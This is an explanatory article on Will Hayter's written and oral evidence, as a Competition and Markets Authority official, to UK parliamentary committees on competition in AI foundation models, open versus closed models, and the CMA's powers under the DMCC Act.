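# Will Hayter's evidence to the UK Parliament on AI competition and large language models

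## Who Will Hayter is and when he gave evidence on AI

Will Hayter is a senior official at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator for competition and consumer protection, where he leads the work on digital markets. Between 2023 and 2025 he gave written and oral evidence on artificial intelligence to committees of both Houses of Parliament. Members wanted to know whether a few large firms would control the technology, and whether the CMA had the powers and staff to act. His fullest written answer is a letter of 9 October 2023 to a House of Lords committee studying large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

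Hayter previously worked at Ofcom, the communications regulator, and in the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street, according to *Will Hayter*, his official CMA biography. In 2021 he became Senior Director of the Digital Markets Unit, a part of the CMA that was preparing for a new law on large digital firms and that operated in "shadow" form until Parliament passed it. He held that post throughout 2023. The CMA made him Executive Director for Digital Markets from 1 February 2024, with a seat on its Board and reporting directly to the chief executive. A CMA staff list updated on 26 May 2026 gives his title as Executive Director, Digital Markets Regulation. In *On track*, a speech he gave in September 2026, Hayter still described himself as in charge of putting the new law into practice.

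### The regulator and the terms

Many UK regulators look after one industry, but the CMA's role covers the whole economy, as it told peers in its *Submission to Lords Industry and Regulators Committee* (2023). It reviews mergers, acts against anti-competitive agreements and firms that abuse a dominant position, studies markets that may be working badly, and enforces consumer law. It has no general duty to make AI safe. In October 2023, at the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's hearing *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the MP Dawn Butler asked Hayter how far the CMA had got in regulating AI, on a scale where the technology's own progress was ten. He declined to give a number and said that the CMA was not aiming to regulate AI at all but was looking for particular problems it might cause, such as a firm gaining market power or consumers being misled.

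Market power is, roughly, a firm's ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing its customers to rivals. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) gave the CMA new powers to deal with it in digital markets from 1 January 2025. After an investigation of up to nine months, the CMA can designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity, such as internet search, if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. It can then set rules for the firm in that activity, called conduct requirements, and impose other remedies where competition is failing. According to Hayter, Google had three conduct requirements in search by September 2026. When he described these powers in 2023, the Act was still a Bill and the CMA did not yet have them.

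In the October 2023 letter, Hayter (2023) defined a foundation model as a machine learning model that learns from vast amounts of data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that works mainly with text. The Lords inquiry was about LLMs, while the CMA had studied foundation models as a whole, and Hayter told the committee that the same issues often apply to both.

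Foundation models also differ in who can access them. Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds. The developer of an open model, which many people call "open-source" or "open access", publishes the weights so that others can run the model on their own machines and adapt it. The developer of a closed model keeps it in-house or offers it only through a service the developer controls.

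### What a committee does with evidence

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that examines a subject and reports on it. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the Lords committee on AI in 2017, explained the procedure to Hayter at the start of a session that appears in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. The hearing is public and webcast. The witness gets a verbatim transcript a few days later to check for errors, and anyone who wants to clarify or add a point can do so in writing.

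The committee then uses the evidence to make recommendations, mostly to the government, as it cannot change the law itself. Butler told Hayter in 2023 that she kept asking what the CMA lacked because his answers would inform the committee's report, and MPs could push the government if they knew what he needed. The process is slow, and the Lords inquiry began on 7 July 2023 but the government's response to its final report did not appear until 2 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's record of the inquiry, *Large language models* (2023). Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a member of the Lords committee, complained at a hearing recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) that the House sometimes doesn't discuss the committee's findings for several months.

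### The record from 2017 to 2025

On 7 November 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release, Hayter gave evidence to Lord Clement-Jones's committee in a session about AI and consumers, alongside Colin Griffiths of Citizens Advice. He introduced himself as a project director at the CMA (Parliament's notice listed him as policy director) and said he had most recently run a study of digital comparison tools, such as price comparison websites. He asked the peers to imagine a company that reads a customer's bank and credit card statements, with permission, and suggests cheaper suppliers for household bills. The company might also notice that the customer is paying for travel insurance already included with the bank account.

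In this optimistic case, such tools might even help vulnerable people counter their own short-term thinking. In the pessimistic case, the technology makes markets harder to navigate, and people lose trust and disengage. When the chairman suggested a kitemark, a label to reassure consumers, Hayter replied that these schemes depend on people knowing what the mark means. He admitted that he had learned of the small blue triangle meant to identify tailored advertisements only through his work.

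The committee's notice for the session, UK Parliament's *What do consumers need to know about AI?* (2017), also listed the effect on consumers of very large technology companies' dominance in AI. Hayter later described the session more narrowly, telling MPs in October 2023 that it had been about comparison sites and automatic switching services. He pointed out that 2017 was also the year of the transformer, the design on which foundation models are based. He described the CMA's 2023 work on foundation models much as he had set out the subject in 2017, as a set of better and worse outcomes, with principles to steer the market towards the better ones.

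His next appearance, before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, was about the DMCC Bill. He gave evidence with Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, and Felicity Algate, a director in his unit. The hearing was the fifth in a series on the Bill, and UK Parliament's *Review of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill* (2023) gives the review's dates as 10 May and 12 June 2023. The CMA also gave oral evidence on 13 June to the Commons committee examining the Bill and sent further comments two weeks later (CMA, 2023). That October, Hayter mentioned the evidence to both committees as part of the CMA's work on the Bill, but did not say who had spoken for the CMA in the Commons. As he told MPs then, the Bill did not refer to AI or any other technology. His later answers on AI rely heavily on the Bill.

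Hayter's October 2023 letter answered a request from the Communications and Digital Committee. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the committee, told a later hearing that it had written to ten regulators to ask how they were preparing for the government's AI white paper, a March 2023 policy document that relied on existing regulators to apply five common principles. The request to the CMA, dated 14 September, went to Cardell. Hayter replied on 9 October with a covering letter, answers to ten questions, and an annex on the risks to competition and consumers that the CMA had identified in its initial review of foundation models. Most of the questions were about capacity, including how many specialists the CMA had, whether it could audit a language model, and where its powers would fall short. Parliament published the document as correspondence on 15 November, titled *Letter to the Chair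 from Will Hayter* (2023).

By then Hayter had given evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, on 25 October, alongside Dame Melanie Dawes, the chief executive of Ofcom. Dawes took the first twenty questions. Much of the rest of the session was about whether the Bill gave the CMA what it needed, and the committee's chair, Greg Clark, was openly dissatisfied with Hayter's replies. The government's AI Safety Summit was a week away. Hayter told MPs that the CMA had no place at the main event because it was about the safety of the most advanced models. He said he had spoken at a fringe event the day before and that the CMA would take part in others.

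Hayter wrote in his covering letter to Baroness Stowell that he looked forward to giving evidence in November. At the hearing on 21 November, however, the CMA's witness was Hayley Fletcher, a director who had led the foundation models review. Baroness Stowell remarked that Fletcher had been "dropped in" at "rather the last minute", but neither gave a reason. As far as the public record goes, Hayter's only contribution to the inquiry into large language models was the letter.

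He returned to the same committee with Cardell on 7 January 2025, this time as an executive director and six days after the new regime began. This session, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), was a general check on the CMA's plans, and AI came up only in the last part. Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked about technology firms that use their dominance to obtain data for training AI, software that scrapes journalists' work from websites, and AI-powered search. Hayter answered on all three topics.

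Lord Knight of Weymouth then asked how the CMA keeps up with new technologies, and whether the enormous cost of generative AI would leave it to a few wealthy companies. Cardell answered both questions, as well as one about quantum computing. Hayter spoke again at the end, saying that the CMA saw no need for a law specifically on AI to deal with problems of market power. The CMA's general view of competition in AI at that date is mostly in Cardell's words.

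No later parliamentary hearing with Hayter as a witness has been found up to December 2026. The CMA sent other people to the two later sessions found: Emma Cochrane and Fletcher to the Business and Trade Committee's *Pricing, competition and consumer protection* (2025), and Cardell to the Industry and Regulators Committee's *Regulators and growth* (2026). Hayter's speech of September 2026 is useful for what the CMA has done since, but it is not evidence to Parliament. He gave it at an event hosted by the News Media Association, a trade body, and the campaign group Reset.

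### Whose words are whose

Hayter wrote the covering letter of October 2023 in the first person, but the attached replies are written as "the CMA" or "we". The committee also treated them as the CMA's. Baroness Stowell called the document the letter from the CMA, and the Bishop of Leeds questioned Fletcher about it as her own organisation's submission. Statements in the replies are therefore the CMA's position, signed by Hayter. In the annex, he summarised risks from the CMA's published review. Cardell's and Fletcher's statements at hearings are their own, even where Hayter would presumably have said much the same.

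The distinction can affect the meaning as well as the credit. The annex describes what could go wrong if certain uncertainties turned out badly. But when the Bishop put the point to Fletcher, the wording was "an increasing concentration of power among big firms", which sounds like something the CMA had observed.

Hayter was careful to stay within his remit. In 2017 he reminded the Lords that an independent authority does not usually speak for the government. When an MP asked him in 2023 to compare the British approach with the EU's AI Act, he said safety, security and data protection were matters for others and answered only on competition. Any favourable remark he made about the government's plans therefore concerns competition and consumer law rather than AI policy in general.

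When Hayter praised the Bill, he was speaking for the CMA, which stood to gain powers from it and, by his own account, had worked with the government for years on the proposals behind it. That does not make his praise wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the few gaps he conceded.

In January 2025, Hayter and his fellow witness declined to name in public the subjects of the CMA's first two SMS investigations, although its board had already chosen them. Hayter told Lord Hall that publishers had raised concerns with the CMA about AI and news, but that it had not recently gathered formal evidence on them, so his account of those concerns carries less weight than a finding. His testimony is strongest on what the CMA thought and what it could legally do on a given date. He claimed little about where AI markets were heading, telling MPs that they were changing week by week and that some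 humility was in order.

The letter is a safer source for dates and figures than the spoken evidence, which also has small uncertainties. Hayter told the Commons committee that the CMA produced a paper on harms from algorithms in 2022, but the letter, from sixteen days earlier, dates the CMA's research paper to 2021. He may have been thinking of work that the CMA and three other regulators published jointly in 2022.

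## How a few firms could come to control foundation models

The annex to the October 2023 letter briefly explains how a few firms could come to control foundation models. Hayter took the explanation from a review the CMA had published three weeks earlier. Developers chiefly need data, computing power and expertise, and if access to these becomes restricted, only a handful of firms can create and maintain the leading models. Those firms would be able to charge unfair prices and impose unfair terms, and might have an incentive to do so. They might also stop offering open models. They would have less reason to innovate, and fewer outsiders would be able to innovate. Hayter added that economic growth and productivity could suffer.

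### Why the inputs matter

According to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the full report of the review, the first stage of training a model can take thousands of gigabytes of data and often occupies hundreds of specialised chips for many days. The report cites an estimate by the consultancy BCG that a new cutting-edge model cost $50 million to $90 million or more in early 2023. Adapting an existing model to a related task cost between $10,000 and $100,000. Most businesses will therefore use a model that someone else has built.

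The CMA's update paper *AI Foundation Models* (2024) gives two reasons why a company with chips to rent might turn away a paying customer. The customer might use the chips to build a competing model. It might also supply that model to a rival of the chip owner's other businesses, such as a search engine or office software. A chip owner with a lot of business to protect could lose more from the rental than it earns.

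Every step of this account depends on conditions that might not hold. In 2023 the CMA did not know whether models would have to keep growing to improve, and it pointed to research in which some models became less accurate beyond a certain size. Developers were also finding ways to shrink models, for instance by training a small model to imitate a large one. The CMA also did not know whether customers would need the best model available. Sorting customer reviews, for example, does not require it, and smaller developers can compete if much of the demand is for such work.

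Early leaders might gain an advantage from their users' data and from spreading training costs over many products. They might equally spend heavily on systems that soon become obsolete, while later entrants learn from their mistakes. The CMA expected concentration only if enough uncertain factors favoured it: proprietary data became essential, models kept growing, and one general model could do most jobs well.

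### A firm that rents its model

Hobley, an invented company, sells software to letting agents. When a tenant reports a broken boiler, the software drafts a reply and books an engineer. Hobley has no model of its own, so it pays a fee to send each message to a large developer's model through an API, a connection that lets two programs exchange data.

In 2023 Hobley would have had plenty of choice. Businesses told the CMA that they had many ways of obtaining a model, could often try one before committing, and found it relatively easy to switch. Some could also multi-home, using several competing suppliers at once. The CMA considered this freedom one of the most important drivers of competition in downstream markets, where firms sell products built on foundation models. A developer that raises its prices will lose customers like Hobley if they can easily leave.

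If the number of good models falls, or if Hobley cannot take its data to a new supplier, it has to absorb a price rise or pass it on to the letting agents. This is the first downstream risk in Hayter's annex, and most of the others are more serious when it is present.

A larger competitor might also gain an advantage from having more users. Each time a letting agent corrects a draft or marks it as helpful, the software company learns something it can use to improve the product, which then attracts more agents. Economists call this a data feedback effect. The CMA thought it would be strong in search, where an answer that helps one person probably helps others who ask the same question, and weaker where each customer's needs are very specific. Two of the organisations it consulted doubted that the effect mattered much, because developers did not feed user responses straight back into their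 models. The CMA thought it too early to judge, but said that automatic, real-time feedback would make the effect matter more.

The letting agents may be hard to win over in any case. Suppose their office software already includes an AI assistant that has learned from years of their emails. Switching to Hobley would mean starting again with a system that has no information about them. The CMA had strong evidence from other digital markets that people tend to stick with defaults. It also had a counterexample in ChatGPT, which became the fastest-growing app in history although OpenAI had little market presence before it.

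Now suppose the developer whose model Hobley rents launches its own software for letting agents. This is vertical integration, in which one firm operates at several levels of the supply chain, and it makes the developer both Hobley's supplier and its competitor. The developer could cut Hobley off or give it a worse version of the model. Whether it would want to depends on which choice is more profitable. If it earns £2 million a year from licences to Hobley and similar firms, but could earn an extra £5 million by taking over their customers, cutting them off would be more profitable. If the extra profit were only £1 million, the developer would do better to keep selling to everyone. It would also gain little by refusing Hobley if Hobley could rent an equally good model elsewhere.

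A partnership can have the same effect without a merger. A cloud company, which rents out computing power, might fund the developer in return for exclusive use of the developer's best model. If the cloud company also sells the office software that letting agents use, it could extend its strength in that market into Hobley's market. Competition authorities call this leveraging. The CMA accepted that both integration and partnerships can make firms more efficient, and that a small developer may need a rich partner to compete at all.

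The tenants also face risks. The software might give one of them false information, such as that the landlord has no duty to repair the boiler. Hayter wrote that harm was more likely where people did not understand that models can generate false information, could not compare the quality of services, or had no means of redress. He listed false information, fraud and fake reviews as immediate dangers of weak competition, and entrenched market power as a longer-term one. By April 2024 the CMA had seen businesses argue that they were not responsible for the information AI tools on their websites gave customers.

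### The CMA's principles

The CMA's review drew on more than 70 developers, businesses, consumer groups and academics. It proposed seven principles, which *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* lists in full. The CMA revised them in April 2024, and the legal news service Out-Law News reported that there were now six.

| Principle | September 2023 | April 2024 |
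|---|---|---|
| Access | Ready access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions | Adds that powerful partnerships and integrated firms should not reduce others' ability to compete |
| Diversity | A lasting mix of business models, open and closed | Also covers the types of model and how developers release them |
| Choice | Enough choice for businesses over how they use models | Extends to consumers and includes freedom to switch |
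| Flexibility | Freedom to switch or to use several models | Now part of choice |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive conduct, such as a firm favouring its own products or forcing customers to take two together | Adds that firms should not use integration or partnerships to shield themselves from competition |
| Transparency | Information about the risks and limits of what models produce | Much the same |
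| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for outputs | Much the same |

The additions on partnerships and integrated firms matter more than the removal of flexibility as a separate heading, which lost nothing. They show that the CMA's concern had shifted towards these partnerships and firms.

Hayter's comments to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in October 2023 help explain why the CMA chose principles. He told Dawn Butler that the CMA was "not aiming to regulate AI". But when Aaron Bell asked whether the UK had got its regulation of Google search and social media wrong, his short answer was yes. He said the traditional tools had not worked well in markets where power builds up so quickly, and that the CMA wanted to act earlier this time. He also warned that badly designed regulation can protect large firms if only they can afford to comply.

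By April 2024, the CMA's tone was sharper. "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns," Cardell said. The letter's annex had covered any firm that might come to control the inputs, while the update paper was mainly about companies that already had market power in other markets. The CMA set out three linked risks: that firms controlling inputs would restrict access to them, that powerful incumbents would use their existing products to distort customers' choices, and that partnerships would strengthen both positions. It had found more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or the chip supplier Nvidia. AI also threatened some of these companies' existing businesses, so they might have a motive as well as the means to steer its development.

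In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission and two US agencies gave a similar warning about control of inputs in a joint statement, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024). This shows that regulators widely shared the concern, but it adds little evidence that the harm was happening. In January 2025 Cardell told the Communications and Digital Committee that the April paper had described "not necessarily emerging concerns but potential areas of concern", which was milder than the language she had used at the time of the paper.

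### Wishful thinking and inevitable concentration

Two members of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee doubted that the CMA could prevent any of this. In November 2023, days into a leadership crisis at OpenAI, the Bishop of Leeds asked Fletcher how, "beyond wishful thinking", the CMA would stop big technology firms from concentrating power and driving out challengers. Fletcher would not discuss OpenAI, but she said the concrete answer was the CMA's principles, which set out what it expected, including fair dealing and access to data, computing power and expertise for the widest possible range of firms.

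She described the market the CMA wanted but did not explain what would make a company give up an advantage to create it. Some of the principles restate competition and consumer law, which firms must obey anyway. Hayter had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a month earlier that future requirements under the Bill could give force to some of the others, so the Bishop's objection was fair at the time.

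Lord Knight raised a more fundamental objection in January 2025, one that does not depend on anyone behaving badly. He argued that generative AI needs so much energy and computing power that only a few very wealthy companies can develop it. Because regulators do not want to hold back those companies' innovation, he said, an anti-competitive market is inevitable.

Suppose, for illustration, that a leading model costs £1 billion a year to train, and that customers together pay £4 billion a year more than it costs to run the models for them. At most four developers can cover their training costs, even if they treat each other fairly and follow a principle of open access to chips. If training costs double and customers' spending stays the same, the limit falls to two.

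Cardell replied to the Communications and Digital Committee that the CMA's job was to avoid that inevitability. She agreed that the computing power required was "phenomenal" and led to partnerships, which often gave smaller firms a route to market. The CMA could use its principles, and now conduct requirements, to make sure a smaller partner could later move to another large firm. Earlier in the session, she had said that many UK innovators would probably not produce a groundbreaking foundation model but might build new products on top of one.

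This comes close to conceding Lord Knight's point about who trains the largest models. Cardell defended the position of companies like Hobley. That is a reasonable aim, since a market with four developers can still serve customers well if those customers can switch freely. But it is less ambitious than the access principle suggests, and it depends on switching remaining easy.

### How large the harm might be

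At the same hearing, Baroness Wheatcroft pressed Hayter on how much the problems the new law was meant to address were already harming the UK. He gave the Communications and Digital Committee two figures from an earlier CMA study of digital advertising, both based on 2018-19 data: about £500 per UK household and £2.4 billion in excess profits.

As Hayter explained, the £500 was the cost of the advertising itself, so it cannot all be an overcharge. The £2.4 billion is closer to a measure of market power, because it is profit beyond what the CMA would expect firms to earn in a competitive market. He warned that both figures were out of date. Neither is about AI, and at most they indicate what can happen in a digital market once a few firms have become entrenched.

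Hayter thought the greater harm was innovation that never happens because new products cannot reach the market, and he admitted that this was very hard to quantify. He may well be right, but then nobody can check the largest part of the CMA's case. It is just as hard, though, to count the inventions that would be lost if regulation discouraged large firms from investing.

### What would settle the dispute

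The CMA's evidence from April 2024 is mixed. More than 330 foundation models were publicly known by then, over 120 of them new since the previous September. But the number of models is a poor guide to how many independent companies can build a leading one. Many people still regarded OpenAI's GPT-4 as a leader more than a year after its release, though Google and Anthropic had published results showing that their models matched or beat it on some tests.

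Nvidia remained the main supplier of AI chips, but several competitors had released or announced their own, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud services many developers already depended on. More chips from these three would weaken Nvidia's position but would not necessarily make developers more independent. Richer firms also had an advantage in recruiting staff, and the press reported that OpenAI was offering researchers up to $10 million a year.

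The 90 partnerships were less restrictive than their number might suggest, because some developers worked with more than one of the firms that might have locked them in. Anthropic had agreements with both Amazon and Google, and the French developer Mistral distributed models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI was the important exception, since Microsoft's was the only outside platform with access to its models.

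In April 2024 the CMA was examining how that partnership might affect competition. Such reviews are an imperfect test of the account. The CMA said that some problematic arrangements might fall outside the merger rules, and that companies might have designed some of them that way. If it decides that it lacks jurisdiction to review a partnership under those rules, the partnership's effect on competition remains an open question.

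Figures from 2023 and 2024 are too old to show who is right at the end of 2026. The first figures to update would be the number of independent developers near the frontier and how many months the followers take to catch up. A lasting gap would support Lord Knight's view. Prices are useful only when compared across equally capable models and alongside the cost of running them, because profit margins can grow while prices fall if costs fall faster.

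Assessing how easily businesses can switch models requires data such as the share of business customers that changed their main model in the past year, and what the change cost them. In 2023 the CMA had only businesses' own accounts of how easy switching was. For computing power, the useful data is how much capacity developers without a large partner can rent, and whether they pay the same price as developers with one.

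If there are few developers but margins are thin and customers often switch developers, Lord Knight is right about the number of firms but wrong that the result is anti-competitive. The market has reached the outcome Hayter's annex warned about if margins are rising, customers rarely switch, and developers without partners cannot get chips.

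## Open and closed models

Hayter said very little about open models. They come up once in the October 2023 letter, in the annex, where he warned that if a handful of firms controlled the leading models, they could have the "ability and incentive to provide models on a closed-source basis only". He listed this with unfair prices and terms as something dominant firms might do to their customers. He did not call closed models wrong in themselves, and his reasoning implies that the CMA has no particular cause for concern when a firm with a closed model faces plenty of rivals.

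*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the final report of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, quotes the CMA's own review as saying that good outcomes would need "a range of models pushing at the frontier", some open and some closed. This is a demanding test, because small open models that lagged behind closed models at the frontier would not meet it. Hayter did not take the argument further, but other witnesses did, and the committee observed that those witnesses' views partly reflected their interests.

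### Degrees of openness

The committee reproduced a scale of how openly developers release their models, drawn up by Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the closed end are models that only the developer's own researchers can use, such as DeepMind's Gopher. In the middle are models that outsiders can use through an API, and at the open end are models that anyone can download and study, such as BLOOM. More open release gives the developer less control over misuse but makes the model easier for outsiders to inspect.

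Solaiman told the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023 that openness is different from access. A researcher may be free to download a large model but have no computer powerful enough to run it.

Licences further complicate the distinction between open and closed models, as OpenUK's *written evidence (LLM0115)* explains. OpenUK, which represents people and businesses working with open technology, said that anyone may use Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, for any purpose. Meta, by contrast, attached commercial restrictions to Llama 2. OpenUK therefore would not call Llama 2 open source, although it had partnered with Meta on the release. It warned that a company imposing such restrictions may gain long-term control over the businesses that grow up around its model. It also said that treating all these releases alike would be like regulating lorries, cars and bicycles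 with the same laws.

### The case for publishing weights

Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a UK-based company that publishes models, made the economic case for open models to the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023. He said GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop, which almost no one can afford. A small firm that starts from an open model avoids most of that cost. Stability had adapted Llama 2 within days, and for a time its version was the best-performing open language model. Users downloaded it about 300,000 times in a month.

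Brooks also argued that an organisation running its own model keeps its data in-house and can examine the model before using it in, for example, an NHS chatbot. He feared that AI would otherwise become as concentrated as the wider digital economy, with its "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers".

Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, drew more on the history of open-source software. Much of cloud computing runs on it, and many British businesses and government agencies use scikit-learn, a free machine learning library that French and American academics developed. People who depend on a shared tool have a reason to improve it, and the improvements attract more users. Draief thought this was especially valuable to a country like the UK, which has no technology giants of its own. He also rejected the idea that secrecy makes models safer, arguing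 that a few engineers in one part of the world will miss problems that a larger group would find.

Adriano Koshiyama, co-chief executive of Holistic AI and another witness on the panel, gave the counterexample of facial recognition models that anyone can download. Openness had helped academics show repeatedly that these models were biased by race, gender and age, but it had not made anyone responsible for fixing them. Nobody had done so, and people were still using them.

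### The case for holding back

Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft said they generally supported open technologies but thought the security risks of powerful, openly available LLMs were serious enough to require more guardrails, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. This position suits the companies because they sell access to closed models. However, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Government's Frontier AI Taskforce and did not sell models, raised similar concerns.

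Hogarth's most important point was that nobody can undo the release of an open model. A developer can change or switch off a closed model if it discovers a dangerous use, but it cannot control other people's copies of weights it has published. Solaiman said that Hugging Face can remove weights from its platform, but this does not affect copies people already have. Hogarth's example was image models that criminals had adapted to generate child sexual abuse material.

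Hayter sided with neither open nor closed developers. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that outsiders did not know what data GPT-4 had been trained on, and that a firm with the leading model attracts the money to stay ahead. He also warned peers not to assume that companies release open models out of altruism. Google developed Android as an open system to catch up with Apple's iPhone, and companies that publish AI models have business reasons too.

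Brooks accepted that a developer cannot recall an open model, but he wanted Parliament to separate the risks. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, the financial regulator should deal with it, whether the model is open or closed. If a very powerful model might help someone make a dangerous biological compound, its developer should have to put it through an evaluation before release. He offered several partial protections against deliberate misuse, including training the model to refuse and filtering requests in the chatbot. These work less well for open models, because someone running the weights at home can bypass the chatbot's filters.

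OpenUK answered that bad actors generally get hold of new technology anyway, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model had shown. The leak is evidence that secrecy can fail, but not that publication adds no risk.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, declined to choose between open and closed models. He said the Government would be "very much in favour" of open source if AI could be frozen in its current state, but he worried about much more powerful models getting into the wrong hands. According to the UK Parliament's transcript, he also said there were "innovation arguments both ways", but he gave only one, that open models help smaller companies to compete. The opposing argument is presumably that a developer has less reason to spend heavily on a model if others can use it for free.

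### What the CMA could judge

The witnesses disagreed about whether open models limit the market power of closed ones, whether they can stay near the frontier, and whether their security risks outweigh the benefits. Hayter's remit was competition, so he could speak to the first two questions. His answers to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about the EU's AI Act and the AI Safety Summit made clear that his remit did not cover security. The CMA's support for a mix of open and closed models is therefore a judgement about competition, not about whether publishing a powerful model is safe.

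An open model can limit what the developer of a closed model charges, because customers can switch to the open one. Suppose Hobley, the invented company that rents a model to answer tenants' messages, could run an open model for £60,000 a year, including chips and staff time. The closed model writes better drafts, which saves Hobley £15,000 a year in corrections. Its developer can therefore charge up to £75,000 a year before Hobley would save money by switching. That limit rises if the closed model improves and the open one does not. Without an open model, only competition from other developers of closed models limits the price.

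Hobley also benefits from open models because their publishers cannot control the copies on Hobley's servers, whereas the developer of a closed model can cut off Hobley's access. The same lack of control worries Hogarth.

This protection is limited because Hobley still needs chips, possibly from the cloud company it is trying to avoid, and the next version of the model may not be open. An old open model restrains prices only while customers are satisfied with it. Draief told the Communications and Digital Committee that large companies that used to publish a great deal had recently become more closed.

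Open models can stay near the frontier only if someone pays to develop them and then gives them away. The research group Epoch told the inquiry that developing a state-of-the-art model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years. In 2023 the funders were companies such as Meta, which had other businesses to support, and the government of Abu Dhabi, which had funded Falcon. Brooks said that Falcon rivalled GPT-3.5, but OpenAI already had the stronger GPT-4. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee forecast in February 2024 that open models would probably not overtake the best closed ones within three years, but would appeal to customers who did not need the best.

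### Rules that only large firms can afford

Hayter's most useful contribution to the debate was about regulation rather than openness. He told the MP Chris Clarkson in October 2023 that regulation, even when needed, can "create barriers for smaller firms to entry and expansion" if only the biggest firms can cope with it. When Clarkson asked whether some larger firms liked regulation for that reason, Hayter said only that there had been "speculation to that effect" and that everyone should be alert to the risk. Dame Melanie Dawes of Ofcom agreed that acting too early can favour incumbents, because they have the resources to answer regulators' requests for information.

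Two weeks after Hayter's hearing, Draief warned the Communications and Digital Committee that very onerous safety tests would leave the market to the few developers who could afford them. If the law required tests costing £2 million before each release, a developer with sales of £1 billion would spend 0.2% of its sales on them, while one with sales of £10 million would spend 20%.

Baroness Stowell asked Solaiman how anyone could test an open model before release if other people would go on to alter it. Solaiman said that developers customarily published a model card, a short document describing a model and its evaluations, although no regulation required this. A law requiring a new test for every altered version would most burden small firms that alter existing models, as Stability had done with Llama 2.

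John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, was more optimistic about testing. He thought independent tests with published results that are easy to understand would encourage competition, as crash-test ratings do among carmakers. Both he and Draief could be right. Much depends on who pays for the tests and whether they apply only to the most powerful models.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a related danger. It can happen through lobbying, or when officials who lack technical knowledge rely on a few industry experts. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned peers that talk of speculative AI risks could give large companies a "government-protected cartel". But supporters of openness were lobbying too. Meta and IBM backed an alliance for "open science", a rival to the industry forum led by Google,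 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

When Baroness Harding asked Hayter in January 2025 what worried him about putting the new digital markets regime into practice, he raised regulatory capture himself, though he was talking about the CMA's own work and not about open models. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the "participative" approach the CMA had promised did not mean "cosiness" with the firms it might designate. The CMA would also seek out their competitors, customers and business partners, as well as consumer groups. It had already published a plain-English summary of its draft guidance for people without lawyers, and it was staggering its first investigations so that small firms would not face several deadlines at once.

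These are sensible precautions against hearing only from the largest companies. Capture can also happen when officials cannot judge technical claims for themselves, and the precautions do less to prevent that.

### What the committee recommended

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the UK would benefit most from a mix of open and closed technologies. It wanted the Government to make market competition an explicit policy objective and to work with the CMA to keep competition in foundation models under close review. Brooks had asked for "open innovation and competition" to be the objective. The committee accepted competition but left out open innovation, and said its recommendation did not mean favouring open models over closed ones, or the reverse.

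It did ask the Government to make sure that regulation would not stifle "low-risk" providers of open models. The effect of this depends heavily on which models count as low-risk, and the CMA cannot decide that alone because the decision is partly about security.

The committee found the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It had asked Camrose what his department was doing about it, and he talked about removing barriers for smaller companies but did not offer stronger internal safeguards. The committee recommended that the department and regulators measure how new policies affect competition, train officials in the technology, have outsiders challenge their plans, and consult on proposed technical standards.

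Communications and Digital Committee records show that the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, wrote to Baroness Stowell again on 16 May 2024, after the Government had responded earlier that month. A new government was in office when the Lords debated the report on 21 November, on a motion recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* quotes Baroness Stowell urging the new government to "avoid policies that limit open source AI development or exclude innovative smaller players". Her plea was broader than the committee's recommendation, which was confined to low-risk models.

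### Open models at the end of 2026

In December 2026 the best open models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. The committee's forecast has held so far. The gap may hardly matter to a company like Hobley, and open models can still limit what it pays. They do less to limit prices for customers who need the strongest model available.

How long the gap stays this small may depend partly on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Open models that keep up through distillation rely on the closed models they are supposed to restrain, and closed developers could widen the gap by guarding their outputs better. Open developers that make their own advances would provide more reliable competition.

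China's lead also complicates Brooks's argument about independence. A British firm that runs a Chinese model on its own servers keeps its data and cannot lose its copy of the model, but it depends on a Chinese developer for the next version.

The security question has become harder since Camrose said he was "wrestling with" it. Today's open models are far more capable than those he would have been content to freeze in 2023, and nobody can recall them. A British ban on publishing powerful models would restrict British developers, but people could still download the Chinese weights. That weakens the case for the UK acting alone to limit the release of models, though it could still regulate how businesses use them.

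## Whether the CMA had the powers to deal with AI

Hayter thought the CMA did not need a law about AI to deal with market power in AI. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in October 2023 that the Bill was flexible because it was written in economic terms. The test for SMS is the same whatever technology a firm uses. In January 2025, with the Act in force, he told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Act could deal with market power in AI markets and with market power that AI creates in other markets.

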